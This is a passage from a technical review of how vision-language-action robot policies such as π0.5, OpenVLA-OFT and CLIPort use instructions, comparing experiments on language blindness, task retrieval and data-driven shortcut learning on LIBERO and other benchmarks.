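| Suite | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture of trained tasks | Correct or nearly so | No coherent movement | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 120 |
| Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 72 |
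| Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 69 |
| Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 | 120 |
| All | 200 (52%) | 59 (15%) | 5 (1%) | 101 (27%) | 16 (4%) | 381 |

The original task, another trained task and the mixtures together make up 69% of the trials. Chen and colleagues call these trials "retrieval-like", a term they use to describe a resemblance, and they state that it makes no claim about the mechanism. For GR00T N1.7 on the same perturbations, 73% of trials were retrieval-like, 14% were correct or nearly so, and 13% were incoherent.

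The labels seem reasonably reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first on whether a trial was retrieval-like in 91% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the seven detailed labels, they agreed in 74% of trials (kappa 0.61). As an automatic check, Chen and colleagues took 99 Goal trials labelled as the original or another trained task and found the recorded demonstration most similar to each. In 87 trials, that demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named.

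The percentages depend heavily on the choice of perturbations. Of the 101 correct or nearly correct trials, 72 come from the 10 cm shift and the reworded locations, where the familiar movement may still succeed. Without those two perturbations, 87% of the remaining 291 trials are retrieval-like and 10% are correct or nearly correct. The researchers also adjusted or dropped some cases by hand to keep the scenes workable. The 69% figure therefore applies to this set of tests, and the rate for ordinary new requests might be quite different. The published 95% interval, 64.5% to 73.7%, is probably too narrow because it treats all trials as independent, although they repeat 117 set-ups.

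### Switching to another trained task

Chen and colleagues treat the 59 switches to another trained task as their main evidence against language blindness, arguing that a blind policy would mostly stay with the original task. That is true where the scene identifies the task, but 44 of the 59 switches happened on Goal, where a blind policy could only guess and about nine in ten guesses would land on some other trained task.

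Their data support a better argument. A policy unaffected by the instruction must produce the same mix of outcomes whichever part of the instruction changes. When only the verb changed, π0.5 did the original Goal task in 27 of 33 trials. When several parts changed at once, it did the original task in 7 of 30 trials, another trained task in 21, and the requested task in none. The words therefore clearly influenced which movement the arm made.

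A lookup of the nearest trained sentence would behave this way, because the original sentence is still the nearest after one verb changes, but another may be nearer after several words change. A result from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, fits the same pattern: when they replaced the object names in Goal instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still completed the original task in 81.5% of episodes. A policy that searched the image for the named object would have had nothing to search for, so presumably the remaining words were enough to identify a trained sentence. With an entirely unrelated sentence, success fell to 11.7%, close to guessing.

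The trials outside Goal provide much less evidence about language. For instance, in all 30 Spatial trials with a new destination, the arm followed the original placement movement. A lookup would produce this result if the original sentence were still the nearest match to the new instruction, but so would a scene shortcut.

### Following an object that has moved

When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, π0.5 handled the change correctly or nearly so in 25 of 30 trials. A policy that replayed fixed coordinates would have closed its gripper beside the object. In nine further trials, they put another item in the target's usual place and then shifted that item by 10 cm. The instruction still named the original target, which was elsewhere on the table, but the arm followed the wrong item to its new position all nine times. The policy was using vision to guide the hand but not to choose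 which object to reach for.

But a 10 cm shift is small. Zhang and colleagues moved three Goal objects by various distances, left their old places empty, and recorded whether the gripper first closed on the requested object.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

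π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback near the gripper can refine a movement without redirecting it. If so, the 10 cm trials show that π0.5 doesn't replay a movement blindly, but they give no reason to think it could find the object anywhere on the table. OpenVLA-OFT barely corrects even for small shifts.

But other experiments seem to favour fixed-coordinate replay. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the internal activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote them into the network at every step while the policy attempted another. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They repeated the intervention on a physical UR10e arm after moving the object 10 to 15 cm, and in all 50 trials the arm released at the recorded position, whether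 it held the wrong block or nothing. They conclude that the policy binds its movements to absolute positions in the workspace.

However, their intervention makes that outcome likely. Activations recorded late in the action expert already reflect the camera images from the earlier episode, so overwriting the current activations with them leaves the current image little influence over the movement. The result shows that those activations encode a path in workspace coordinates. The 10 cm trials are better evidence of how an unmodified policy uses its camera. But Grant and colleagues mention an unmodified policy that dropped the soup off the table after the basket had moved only five centimetres, so visual correction may be weaker for places to put things than for things to grasp.

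### Names that stand for places

If the arm adjusts to whatever it finds near the end of a familiar movement, the instruction may be selecting a place rather than a full path. Li (2025) proposed this before the 2026 papers, in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, and called it "spatial overfitting". When told to pick up the cream cheese, such a policy reaches for whatever object is where the cream cheese was in training.

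In five of the Object suite's tasks, the target is at the centre of the scene, and in the other five it is at the top right. Li gave the cream-cheese instruction for all the central targets and the alphabet-soup instruction for all the others. With these two instructions, π0 still put each scene's usual target in the basket in 94% of episodes, and OpenVLA-OFT in 99%. When the target was anywhere else, both scored 0%. OpenVLA-OFT does these tasks equally well with no instruction, so its result can be explained without assuming that it links words to locations. π0 fails most of them without an instruction, which makes Li's explanation more plausible for π0. But π0 might need only some familiar sentence to function normally, and then base its actions on the scene.

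Zhang and colleagues designed a test that separates these possibilities. They left an Object scene unchanged but gave the training instruction for another item in it. They chose pairs of scene and instruction in which three places differed: where the scene's usual target is, where the requested item was in its own demonstrations, and where the requested item is now. A policy using a scene shortcut goes to the first place, one using an instruction shortcut goes to the second, and one that grounds the instruction in the scene goes to the third.

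| Policy | Scene's usual target | Requested item's training place | Requested item itself | Elsewhere | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 200 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 | 200 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 | 200 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 | 200 |

This result is the strongest behavioural evidence for the retrieval view, because π0 and π0-FAST almost always went to a place that neither the scene's usual task nor the item's current position could explain. The view does not fit every policy, since OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, a small and fast VLA, followed the scene in every episode.

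Jiang and colleagues report results that are hard to reconcile with this. They too kept Object scenes fixed and asked for another visible item, but π0.5 headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested item in 13.0%. The figures for GR00T N1.7 were 96.5% and 1.3%, so its near-zero swap score on Object could well come from a scene shortcut.

The suite's layout may explain some of the disagreement about π0.5. If both items have the same training place, an instruction shortcut also leads to the original target, and Jiang and colleagues did not limit their test to pairs with different training places. But where the places differ, an instruction shortcut should often have led π0.5 to a third item, and by their figures this happened in at most 0.5% of trials. The two groups may also have used different π0.5 weights. It will remain unclear how often π0.5 takes each shortcut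 in these scenes until someone runs both tests on the same weights.

There is little evidence from other tasks. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a policy trained to put a named fruit on a plate grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes after that fruit had switched positions with another. In the rest, the arm went to the old location. The paper attributes this to a memorized scene layout. But the instruction was unchanged, so a policy that had memorized a location for each fruit name would also have sent the arm there.

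### The internal state behind the choice

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the selected task could be identified from π0.5's internal computations. The model's action expert receives the camera image and the instruction only through the key-value cache, a set of vectors that the rest of the network computes from both. The researchers took 45 Goal trials in which the arm had performed another trained task, and computed the cache for the altered instruction and for each of the ten trained instructions, keeping the image the same. In 34 trials, the trained instruction with the cache nearest to that of the altered instruction was the one for the task the arm had performed. That instruction was among the nearest three in 43 trials. Simple word matching between the instructions identified the task in 22.

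This comes close to measuring k(l), with the network's own vectors supplying the distance. But the analysis covers only trials in which a switch had occurred, and a correlation can't tell whether the cache caused it. So Chen and colleagues substituted the cache of each trained instruction, again with the image unchanged, and let the action expert predict its next movement. The change in the prediction pointed towards the demonstrated movement for the substituted instruction, with a cosine of 0.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment.)

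They then tried to redirect whole episodes on Object by replacing the cache at every step with one computed from another task's instruction and opening image. Over 50 pairs of tasks with four trials each, the arm ended nearer the other task's target in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 controls that kept the original task's cache. The corresponding replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 trials. π0.5 changed course in all four trials for 25 pairs and in none for 21. Shared training places might explain this split, because retrieving a place where the arm was already heading would change nothing.

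No redirected trial completed the other task. This is unsurprising because the inserted cache froze the camera view at the start of an episode from a different scene, so the arm couldn't correct its approach. The cache also contained that scene's image, so the words alone may not have caused the redirection. Li avoided both problems in tests on π0 by changing only the internal states of the text tokens and keeping the live image. With blank text, π0 completed 28% of Object tasks and 16% of Goal tasks. When Li added text-token states averaged over demonstrations of the right task, it completed 94% and 82%.

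Li then used the same method on 20 new tasks that combine halves of trained ones, such as grasping the cream cheese as in one task and placing it on the cabinet as in another. π0 completed 9% of them from the instruction alone, but 83% when Li gradually shifted the text states from the first trained task to the second. It completed 69% when Li just switched from one trained instruction to the other halfway through. π0 could carry out both halves but usually failed to map the new instruction to the right pair.

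All these interventions show that the internal state for an instruction can control where the arm goes, but not that the policy uses a lookup. A grounded policy also needs such a state and would also change direction if that state were replaced. For example, when Chen and colleagues used recorded camera frames from a real UR5e arm, replacing only the instruction's part of the cache redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about a fifth for replacing only the image's part. Policies trained with Equivariant Counterfactual Training, their proposed remedy, gave similar proportions to a policy trained on a single layout, even though these policies reached objects in new positions far more often.

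## The view that policies follow language when their training data required it

OpenVLA-OFT behaves the same on Object scenes when the instruction is changed, yet it completes 97.9% of the Goal tasks, which no policy could do without the instruction. A third view attributes this difference to the training data. On this view, a policy learns to use the instruction where it needed it to predict the recorded movements, and learns to ignore it where the scene alone was enough to identify the task.

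Lian and colleagues call the cause "information collapse" and attribute it to how people record demonstrations. An operator usually repeats one task many times in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in the image nearly always comes with "open the cabinet", and a bottle with "pick up the bottle". The instruction then adds almost no information to the image. The policy they trained without language fits this explanation, since it failed only on the Goal suite of LIBERO. But the view also needs evidence from policies trained with language.

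### Setting the sentence against the scene

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) borrowed a method called cue conflict from research on human perception. An experimenter gives an observer two conflicting cues to the same fact and checks which one the response follows. For a LIBERO policy, the scene and the instruction are both cues to the task. Xie and Alanwar began each episode from a fixed starting position of one task and gave the policy the instruction for another task possible in the same scene.

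They tested six versions of that instruction: the training sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, the sentence with its letters replaced at random, and an empty string. In total, they ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5. They counted the first task whose success condition was met as the one the policy had done, which let them distinguish an arm that did the old task from one that did nothing useful.

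Goal allows nine swaps per scene and Object allows five. Spatial allows none, because all ten of its tasks end with a bowl on a plate, so there Xie and Alanwar only degraded the correct instruction. These are the shares of swapped Goal episodes in which each policy completed the requested task:

| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
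| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Random letters or blank | 10–13% | 7–12% |

On Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0% to 1% of swapped episodes at every level and the scene's own task in 97% to 100%, so the intact sentence had no more effect than random letters.

These figures came from separate weights for each suite, which might have explained the contrast. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites. It completed the requested task in 98% of swapped episodes on Goal and in 0% on Object. This is probably the most informative result in the study, because it means that the same policy used the instruction only in the scene where the demonstrations had made it necessary.

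But the Goal half of the test is easier than it sounds, because all ten Goal tasks share one layout that fits every request equally well. Starting from one task's opening state and asking for another is therefore close to an ordinary test episode. On Object, the swapped sentence conflicts with a layout that the policy has seen only with another request. The comparison shows that OpenVLA-OFT uses the sentence when the scene fits several tasks and follows the scene when the two conflict. It doesn't show what would happen on Goal if something in the image also indicated the task, which Xie and Alanwar tested separately with a coloured tag.

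π0.5 behaved differently on Object. It completed the requested task in 28% of swapped episodes, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in 42%. With an unreadable version of the correct instruction, its success on Object fell to between 62% and 72%, while OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 97% or more. So π0.5 had kept some dependence on a sentence it didn't need. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the training recipe determines how completely a policy drops a redundant cue. This counts against the stronger claim in information collapse, that redundant data prevent a policy from learning to depend on the instruction at all.

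The 42% would also fit the retrieval view, because an arm that goes to where the requested item stood in the training demonstrations will often complete neither task. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 did this in most of their Object trials. Xie and Alanwar recorded completed tasks but not where the gripper went, so their figures can't show whether the same thing happened in their trials.

### The default task

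When the sentence was unreadable, OpenVLA-OFT still scored about 10% on Goal because it defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove, regardless of the original request. The test has 90 combinations of scene and swapped request, and each task is the requested one in nine of them. A policy that always turns on the stove therefore scores 9 out of 90, or 10%, without understanding any of the requests.

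π0.5 also had a single default task, which is more surprising. Flow matching can represent many ways of acting in the same situation, so one might have expected π0.5 to spread its attempts over the ten tasks. But a garbled sentence is still an input, and the network's response to it need not be an average of its responses to the trained sentences. A policy with a blank instruction and a policy trained without language can both score 10% on Goal while doing quite different things.

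Translating the instructions has much the same effect as using random letters. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO instructions in nine languages other than English. Its success rate on Goal fell from 97.9% to between 6.4% and 15.2%, while on Object it stayed between 73.2% and 97.8%. Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Thai each lowered success on Object by about 20 to 25 points, whereas Xie and Alanwar's random letters had almost no effect there, so an unfamiliar script may also disrupt the network in some other way.

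With French and Spanish instructions, success on Object stayed above 97%, but on Goal it was only 15.2% and 11.2%, respectively. The language model inside OpenVLA-OFT had presumably seen some French and Spanish during pretraining, but the policy seems to have learned little beyond what the Goal demonstrations required, which was to tell ten English sentences apart.

### Changing the request halfway through

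If training data determine when a policy uses language, the instruction should matter less after the start of a Goal episode, because the image then shows which task is under way. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReSteer* by starting a Goal task, switching to another task's instruction at various points, and measuring how often the policy completed the new task. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 25.2% of trials, π0.5 in 40.3%, and MolmoAct, a VLA trained to reason about space, in 29.5%. All three succeed more than 90% of the time when the instruction stays the same. Switching worked early in an episode but became much less reliable as the episode went on.

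Chen, Tian and colleagues attribute this to recording each task separately, which leaves language informative for only a small part of each demonstration. But a failed switch can have another cause. No demonstration shows how to open a drawer from a state in which the gripper is already carrying a bowl, so a policy might respond to the new sentence and still fail. They therefore also estimated, without running episodes, how much the instruction changes the policy's movements in a given state s:

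I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L).

The first term is the uncertainty about the action A when the instruction L could be any of the trained ones, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is known. If the difference is near zero, the policy does the same thing whatever the instruction. Across policies and training variants, this difference correlated with success at switching (r = 0.74), and more strongly among versions of π0.5 (above 0.9). So at least part of the problem is that the instruction has stopped affecting the action, although the correlation doesn't show how large a part.

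### Which benchmarks give the task away

The most direct way to measure how much a benchmark's scenes reveal about the task is to train a policy without language and see how far its success drops. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, using a policy with only 48.9 million parameters and no large language model. Removing language lowered its success on LIBERO's Goal suite from 95.8% to 9.2%, but lowered it by at most 11.2 points on the other LIBERO suites. Lian and colleagues found the same pattern in a far larger model, so it evidently comes from the suites rather than from a particular architecture.

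They also trained a small classifier alongside the policy to name the task from the policy's visual features. Without language, its accuracy on the first frame of a Goal episode was 8.6%, about chance. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for two arms, it was above 99.9%, so the opening image almost always identifies the task. Policies trained without language scored slightly higher on RoboTwin than those trained with it, at 78.5% against 75.8% in the standard scenes and 76.1% against 73.4% in scenes with randomized appearance. The researchers suggest that an unnecessary instruction may do slight harm, but they report only one training seed, so the gap could be chance variation between training runs. The scene mostly identifies the task in RoboCasa too, since performance fell only three points when Lian and colleagues hid the instruction.

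The evidence from SimplerEnv, which simulates the real set-ups behind the Bridge and Fractal demonstrations, is less clear. Lian and colleagues' policy trained without language failed there, but perhaps only because the images looked unfamiliar. Other policies do follow the scene rather than the instruction in SimplerEnv. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that three broadly trained policies, when told to put a spoon on a towel, consistently carried out "pick up the coke" instead. The spoon task comes from Bridge and the Coke task only from Fractal.

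The evidence from CALVIN, in which a robot carries out up to five instructions in a row, is indirect. *CounterAlign* (2026) reports that a form of counterfactual supervision improved on ordinary behaviour cloning by only a small margin on CALVIN, and notes that the benchmark's states and actions are more diverse. The gain would probably be larger if policies could infer the tasks from the scenes alone, but a small gain can have many causes. There does not seem to have been a comparable test on RLBench, another common simulated benchmark.

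### What audits of the training data measure

The instructions in large collections of real demonstrations look repetitive. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct instructions in several of these collections in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*. In their table, RT-1 is the collection that Lian and colleagues call Fractal, and ALFRED is a household-task dataset designed around language.

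| Dataset | Sentences | Distinct sentences | Share distinct | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.72% | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |

Wanna and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the instructions are distinct in every dataset commonly used to train VLAs. They examined only the text, so this figure doesn't show whether the scene predicts the instruction, which is what matters for the data view. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task, all with the same sentence, so its share could hardly exceed 2% however varied the tasks were. Repeated instructions can still be necessary. LIBERO-Goal has only ten distinct sentences, but a policy fails without them.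 A policy could ignore the instructions in a dataset with a different sentence for every scene if the scene alone were enough to identify the task.

A count of verbs and objects in the RT-1 data shows that the robot often has to pick a banana but never has to move one, and that "knock" goes mostly with cans. Noun lock-in depends on pairings like these.

Xing and colleagues analysed the opening image and instruction of each episode in 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations. Each dataset is much less diverse than ordinary image collections, and images from different datasets form clusters with little overlap. A policy can therefore often infer the dataset from how a scene looks, which narrows down the task.

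They express the consequence with a simple model. Suppose a collection consists of two equally large parts. Let u stand for what should determine the movement, such as the instruction and the target's position, and v for something that shouldn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each part u and v are independent, but the parts share no values of either. The viewpoint then reveals which part an episode comes from, which is exactly one bit of information about u. Dividing by the average entropy of the two variables gives

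2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within each part. With one task and one viewpoint per part, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task completely. With five equally common tasks and four viewpoints per part, C is about 8.6 and the ratio falls to 0.32.

In the second case, the viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the task, but a policy needs another log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits to choose among the five tasks in each part, and the viewpoint can't supply them. In experiments on LIBERO-Spatial, Xing and colleagues found that more variety within each part made VLAs less likely to do the task that went with the viewpoint. But variety helped only if it was independent of the task. When they gave each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, a small VLA called MiniVLA never succeeded once the pairing changed.

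### The coloured tag that was not learned

The evidence so far is mostly a comparison between suites. Xie and Alanwar call the ordering of Goal, Spatial and Object a correlation over three suites, which differ in more than the redundancy of their instructions. To test whether redundancy was the cause, they made the Goal instructions redundant and changed nothing else. They painted a coloured square in the top-left corner of the main camera image in every training frame, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images with the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, and trained a second policy, as a control, on the same demonstrations without the square.

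The policy trained with the squares did not neglect the sentence as the Object policy does, which suggests that redundancy alone does not lead a policy to neglect language. When the square indicated one task and the sentence another, the policy completed the task in the sentence in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. Removing the square at test time, or recolouring it to match the sentence, changed the results by no more than five points at any level of degradation.

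Although the square identified the task in every training frame, the policy did not learn to use it, even as a backup. When the sentence was unreadable, the policy completed the task that the square indicated in 7% to 8% of episodes, which is no better than guessing.

Xie and Alanwar explain this as a head start. OpenVLA had already learned to act on instructions from its 970,000 pretraining demonstrations, so the sentence could account for the choice of task early in fine-tuning, and little error remained from which to learn the square. A toy model with two tasks shows why that would matter. Let x be the strength of the evidence that the network draws from the sentence, and y the strength of the evidence from the square. The network gives the correct task the probability

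p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)).

With the loss −log p, training increases y at a rate proportional to 1 − p. This quantity is 0.5 at the start, when x and y are both 0, and about 0.007 once the sentence alone has raised x to 5, so the network then learns the square about 75 times more slowly. On this account, the data determine whether a policy needs a cue, but when either of two cues would suffice, the policy adopts the one with the head start. Xie and Alanwar compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green, while children who can't yet read are not slowed.

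The explanation is plausible, but Xie and Alanwar proposed it after seeing the result and haven't tested it by varying the head start. It also has to account for Object, where the policy followed the layout even though OpenVLA had the same experience with instructions and each sentence identified the task just as reliably. They answer that the vision encoder already represents layouts, but a pretrained vision encoder should have no trouble with a coloured square either. One difference may be that a policy has to attend to the layout anyway to grasp anything, whereas the square is useless for moving the arm. The square was also small, covering 1.6% of one of the policy's two camera images, and the training was fairly short, with 15,005 steps that adjusted only a limited set of added weights.

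Other irrelevant visual cues do override the instruction. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a policy was trained on one group of LIBERO tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right. When the researchers swapped the viewpoints, the policy never completed the requested task and often did a task from the group it had seen from that viewpoint in training. Xing and colleagues saw the same tendency on a real arm after fine-tuning π0 on two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. With the viewpoints swapped, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials.

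π0's pretraining on instructions had not protected it, so a head start for language isn't always enough. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks first learn the features that vary most across the training data. A new viewpoint changes nearly every pixel, while a new tag colour changes one corner. This would explain why policies learned the viewpoint and not the tag, but no experiment has yet compared large and small cues under otherwise equal conditions.

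The real-arm experiment also provides the causal evidence that the tag did not. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint alone no longer determined the task. The policy then stopped defaulting to the task previously paired with the viewpoint, and its success rate rose from 20% to 75%.

### What each view predicts for a new scene

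Suppose someone trains a policy on the four LIBERO suites, then rearranges familiar objects so that the alphabet soup is somewhere it never was in the demonstrations. They then tell the policy to put the soup in the basket.

If a policy ignores language, the arm will do the task from whichever training scene looks most like the table in front of it. Asking for a different object, such as the butter, will make no difference, and neither will rewording the request.

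The retrieval view predicts that a request for butter will redirect the arm, but to where the butter stood in training rather than where it is now. Moving the soup a few centimetres should do no harm, because the policy can use the camera image to correct the end of the movement. If the soup is on the far side of the table, the arm will reach for the soup's old position and close on another object or on nothing.

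On the data view, the outcome depends on which demonstrations the table resembles. If it looks like the Goal scene, where the policy needed the sentence, the request should determine what the arm attempts. If it looks like an Object scene, the policy is more likely to attempt the usual task for that layout, although the tag experiment and the results for π0.5 show that policies don't always follow the scene just because the instruction was redundant in training. Either way, the policy will probably not find the soup, because no LIBERO suite required it to look for a named item in many different places. Only this view predicts that the same architecture would do better after training on demonstrations in which several requests share each scene and each named object appears all over the table.

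## Wrong object, colour or place: which parts of an instruction fail

Tests that change only the object, colour or destination in an instruction show that policies follow some of these changes better than others. A policy that ignored language would carry on with its usual task in all three cases. The oldest of these tests used CLIPort, a 2021 system whose simple design makes it fairly easy to see how a policy can recognise every word in an instruction and still reach for the wrong object.

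### How CLIPort turns a sentence into a heat map

CLIPort uses two parallel networks, called streams, to choose where on the table to pick something up and where to put it down. The spatial stream receives colour and depth images and learns from the demonstrations alone how things can be gripped and fitted together. The semantic stream receives only the colour image and processes it with CLIP, whose weights stay fixed.

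CLIP's text encoder compresses the whole instruction into one vector of 1,024 numbers. A further layer shortens it to a vector g with one number for each channel of the visual features. The semantic stream then multiplies the features f at every image location (u, v) by that same vector, channel by channel:

f′_c(u, v) = g_c · f_c(u, v).

After three such steps and a merge with the spatial stream, the network scores every pixel, and the arm picks at the pixel with the highest score. To choose where to place the object, the network takes a small crop around the picking point, compares it in 36 rotations with features from the whole table, and selects the best match.

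*CLIPort* compares this system with a version that had no language input. These are the scores out of 100, with partial credit, after training on 1,000 demonstrations of each task.

| Task | Familiar colours or objects: no language | Familiar: CLIPort | New colours or objects: no language | New: CLIPort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put blocks in bowls | 64.7 | 100 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| Stack a pyramid of blocks | 4.5 | 98.8 | 5.8 | 41.3 |
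| Pack pairs of boxes | 52.4 | 98.2 | 54.1 | 71.5 |
| Pack household objects in order | 46.3 | 96.2 | 37.3 | 71.9 |

The version without language scores surprisingly well on some tasks, probably in part because each system could keep acting until the simulator signalled that the task was complete. CLIPort clearly used the sentence when the colours were familiar, but with new colours it did little better on the bowl task than the version without language, even though CLIP's training captions included many uses of words like "pink". The test was also easier than it sounds, because red, green and blue appeared in both sets of colours.

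Colour words could carry over from one task to another. A version trained on all ten tasks scored 45.8 on the bowl task with new colours. When the other tasks' demonstrations included those colours, the score rose to 75.7.

On a real arm, the researchers saw a failure similar to those later reported in VLAs. Their training set had a single example with yellow blocks, which went into a blue bowl, and the system then tended to put yellow blocks in blue bowls whatever the instruction. One or two examples of a colour going into different bowls were enough to make it follow the instruction. Given the made-up noun "dax", it defaulted to the most familiar object. It also did poorly when asked for "the middle square hole", which requires comparing several holes.

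### Known words in new combinations

New colours test a policy's vocabulary, but a harder test is whether it can combine words it already knows. In *Programmatically Grounded, Compositionally Generalizable Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained CLIPort on its ten tasks, tested it on four new ones that recombined their shapes, colours, locations and actions, and compared it with their own system, ProgramPort. The ranges cover training on one task or on all ten, with 100 or 1,000 demonstrations.

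| New combination | CLIPort | ProgramPort |
|---|---|---|
| Pack a shape into a box of a given colour | 18.2–24.0 | 64.0–76.3 |
| Pack a shape into a box at a given location | 8.3–13.7 | 56.0–67.1 |
| Separate piles, with a location in the request | 39.9–48.1 | 68.4–72.4 |
| Push a coloured shape into a coloured square at a given location | 2.4–7.6 | 32.3–40.2 |

Training CLIPort on ten times as many demonstrations hardly improved its score on the coloured boxes. The score rose from 23.0 to 24.0 when the model was trained on single tasks and fell from 19.0 to 18.2 when it was trained on all of them.

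ProgramPort first parses the sentence into a small program. For "blue hexagon", it maps where the image looks blue and where it looks like a hexagon, then keeps the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so only something that is both blue and a hexagon gets high values. When Wang and colleagues replaced these maps with the objects' true outlines, ProgramPort's score rose from 38.7 to 96.3 on the bowl task and from 54.0 to 98.0 on packing shapes. The main difficulty in those tasks was evidently finding the right object rather than moving it.

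The comparison favours ProgramPort somewhat. Its programmers wrote the dictionary that the parser uses, so it starts with grammatical knowledge that CLIPort has to learn. The pushing task also involves movements that neither system was trained to make with such shapes, so CLIPort's very low score there can't be attributed to language alone.

Gkanatsios, Jain and colleagues (2023) focused on relations between objects in *Energy-based Models are Zero-Shot Planners for Compositional Scene Rearrangement*. Trained on 100 demonstrations of each relation, CLIPort scored 44 on "left of", 43 on "right of", 45 on "behind" and 55 on "in front of". When one object had to satisfy several relations at once, such as being to the right of a yellow cube and to the left of a red cylinder, the score fell to 12. Training CLIPort on such requests raised it only to 15.

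Their own system, SREM, scored 91 on the combined requests after training on single relations. It learns a separate function E_k for each relation, which is low when the objects' positions x satisfy that relation. For a longer request it adds the functions,

E(x) = E₁(x) + E₂(x) + …,

and shifts the planned positions step by step towards a lower total. Combining relations is therefore built into the method.

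CLIPort failed on about half of the single relations, so difficulty combining relations doesn't fully explain its score of 12. Its results were also lower than the original ones partly because Gkanatsios and colleagues didn't let it retry until the simulator reported success. Whether new colours or new objects caused more failures varied between tests. In Gkanatsios and colleagues' other tests, new colours lowered CLIPort's average on single relations from 47 to 39, and new types of object lowered it to 19. In CLIPort's original tests, performance fell far more with new colours on the bowl task than with new household objects in packing.

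### Why "the red block left of the blue bowl" can fail

If a sentence vector were the sum of its word vectors, "the red block left of the blue bowl" and "the blue block left of the red bowl" would have the same vector, and no later computation could tell them apart. If the network scored each object by how many of the words fit it, a red block would get two points, for "red" and "block", but so would a blue block, a red bowl and a blue bowl.

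Getting this right requires binding, which means attaching each adjective to its own noun, and then taking two steps in the correct order. Let red(x), for example, be a number between 0 and 1 for how red object x looks. The policy has to find the bowl first and then use the bowl's position to choose among the blocks:

y* = the y with the largest min[ blue(y), bowl(y) ],

x* = the x with the largest min[ red(x), block(x), left(x, y*) ].

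Taking the minimum rules out the red bowl and the blue block, which each match only one of the two words. The function left(x, y*) has two arguments, so you can't tell from a block alone whether it is the right one.

CLIP's text encoder takes account of word order, and CLIPort's later layers combine information from large parts of the image, so the system could in principle learn these steps. But it would have to learn them from examples that cover only a small share of the possible sentences. In their tests of new colours and objects, Gkanatsios and colleagues trained on seven colours and four types of object, which give 28 descriptions. With four relations, these 15 terms make 28 × 27 × 4 = 3,024 instructions if every pairing of two different descriptions is allowed. With 100 demonstrations of each relation, training covers at most 400 of them, or 13%. A policy can handle the rest if it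 has learned what each word contributes, but not if it has learned whole sentences as labels.

VLAs represent each token of the sentence separately instead of compressing the whole sentence into one vector. Attention could link the token for "red" to the one for "block" and both to a patch of the image, so VLAs are better equipped for binding than CLIPort was. But they are still trained only to produce the right movement, which often doesn't require binding.

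### Changing one part of the instruction to π0.5

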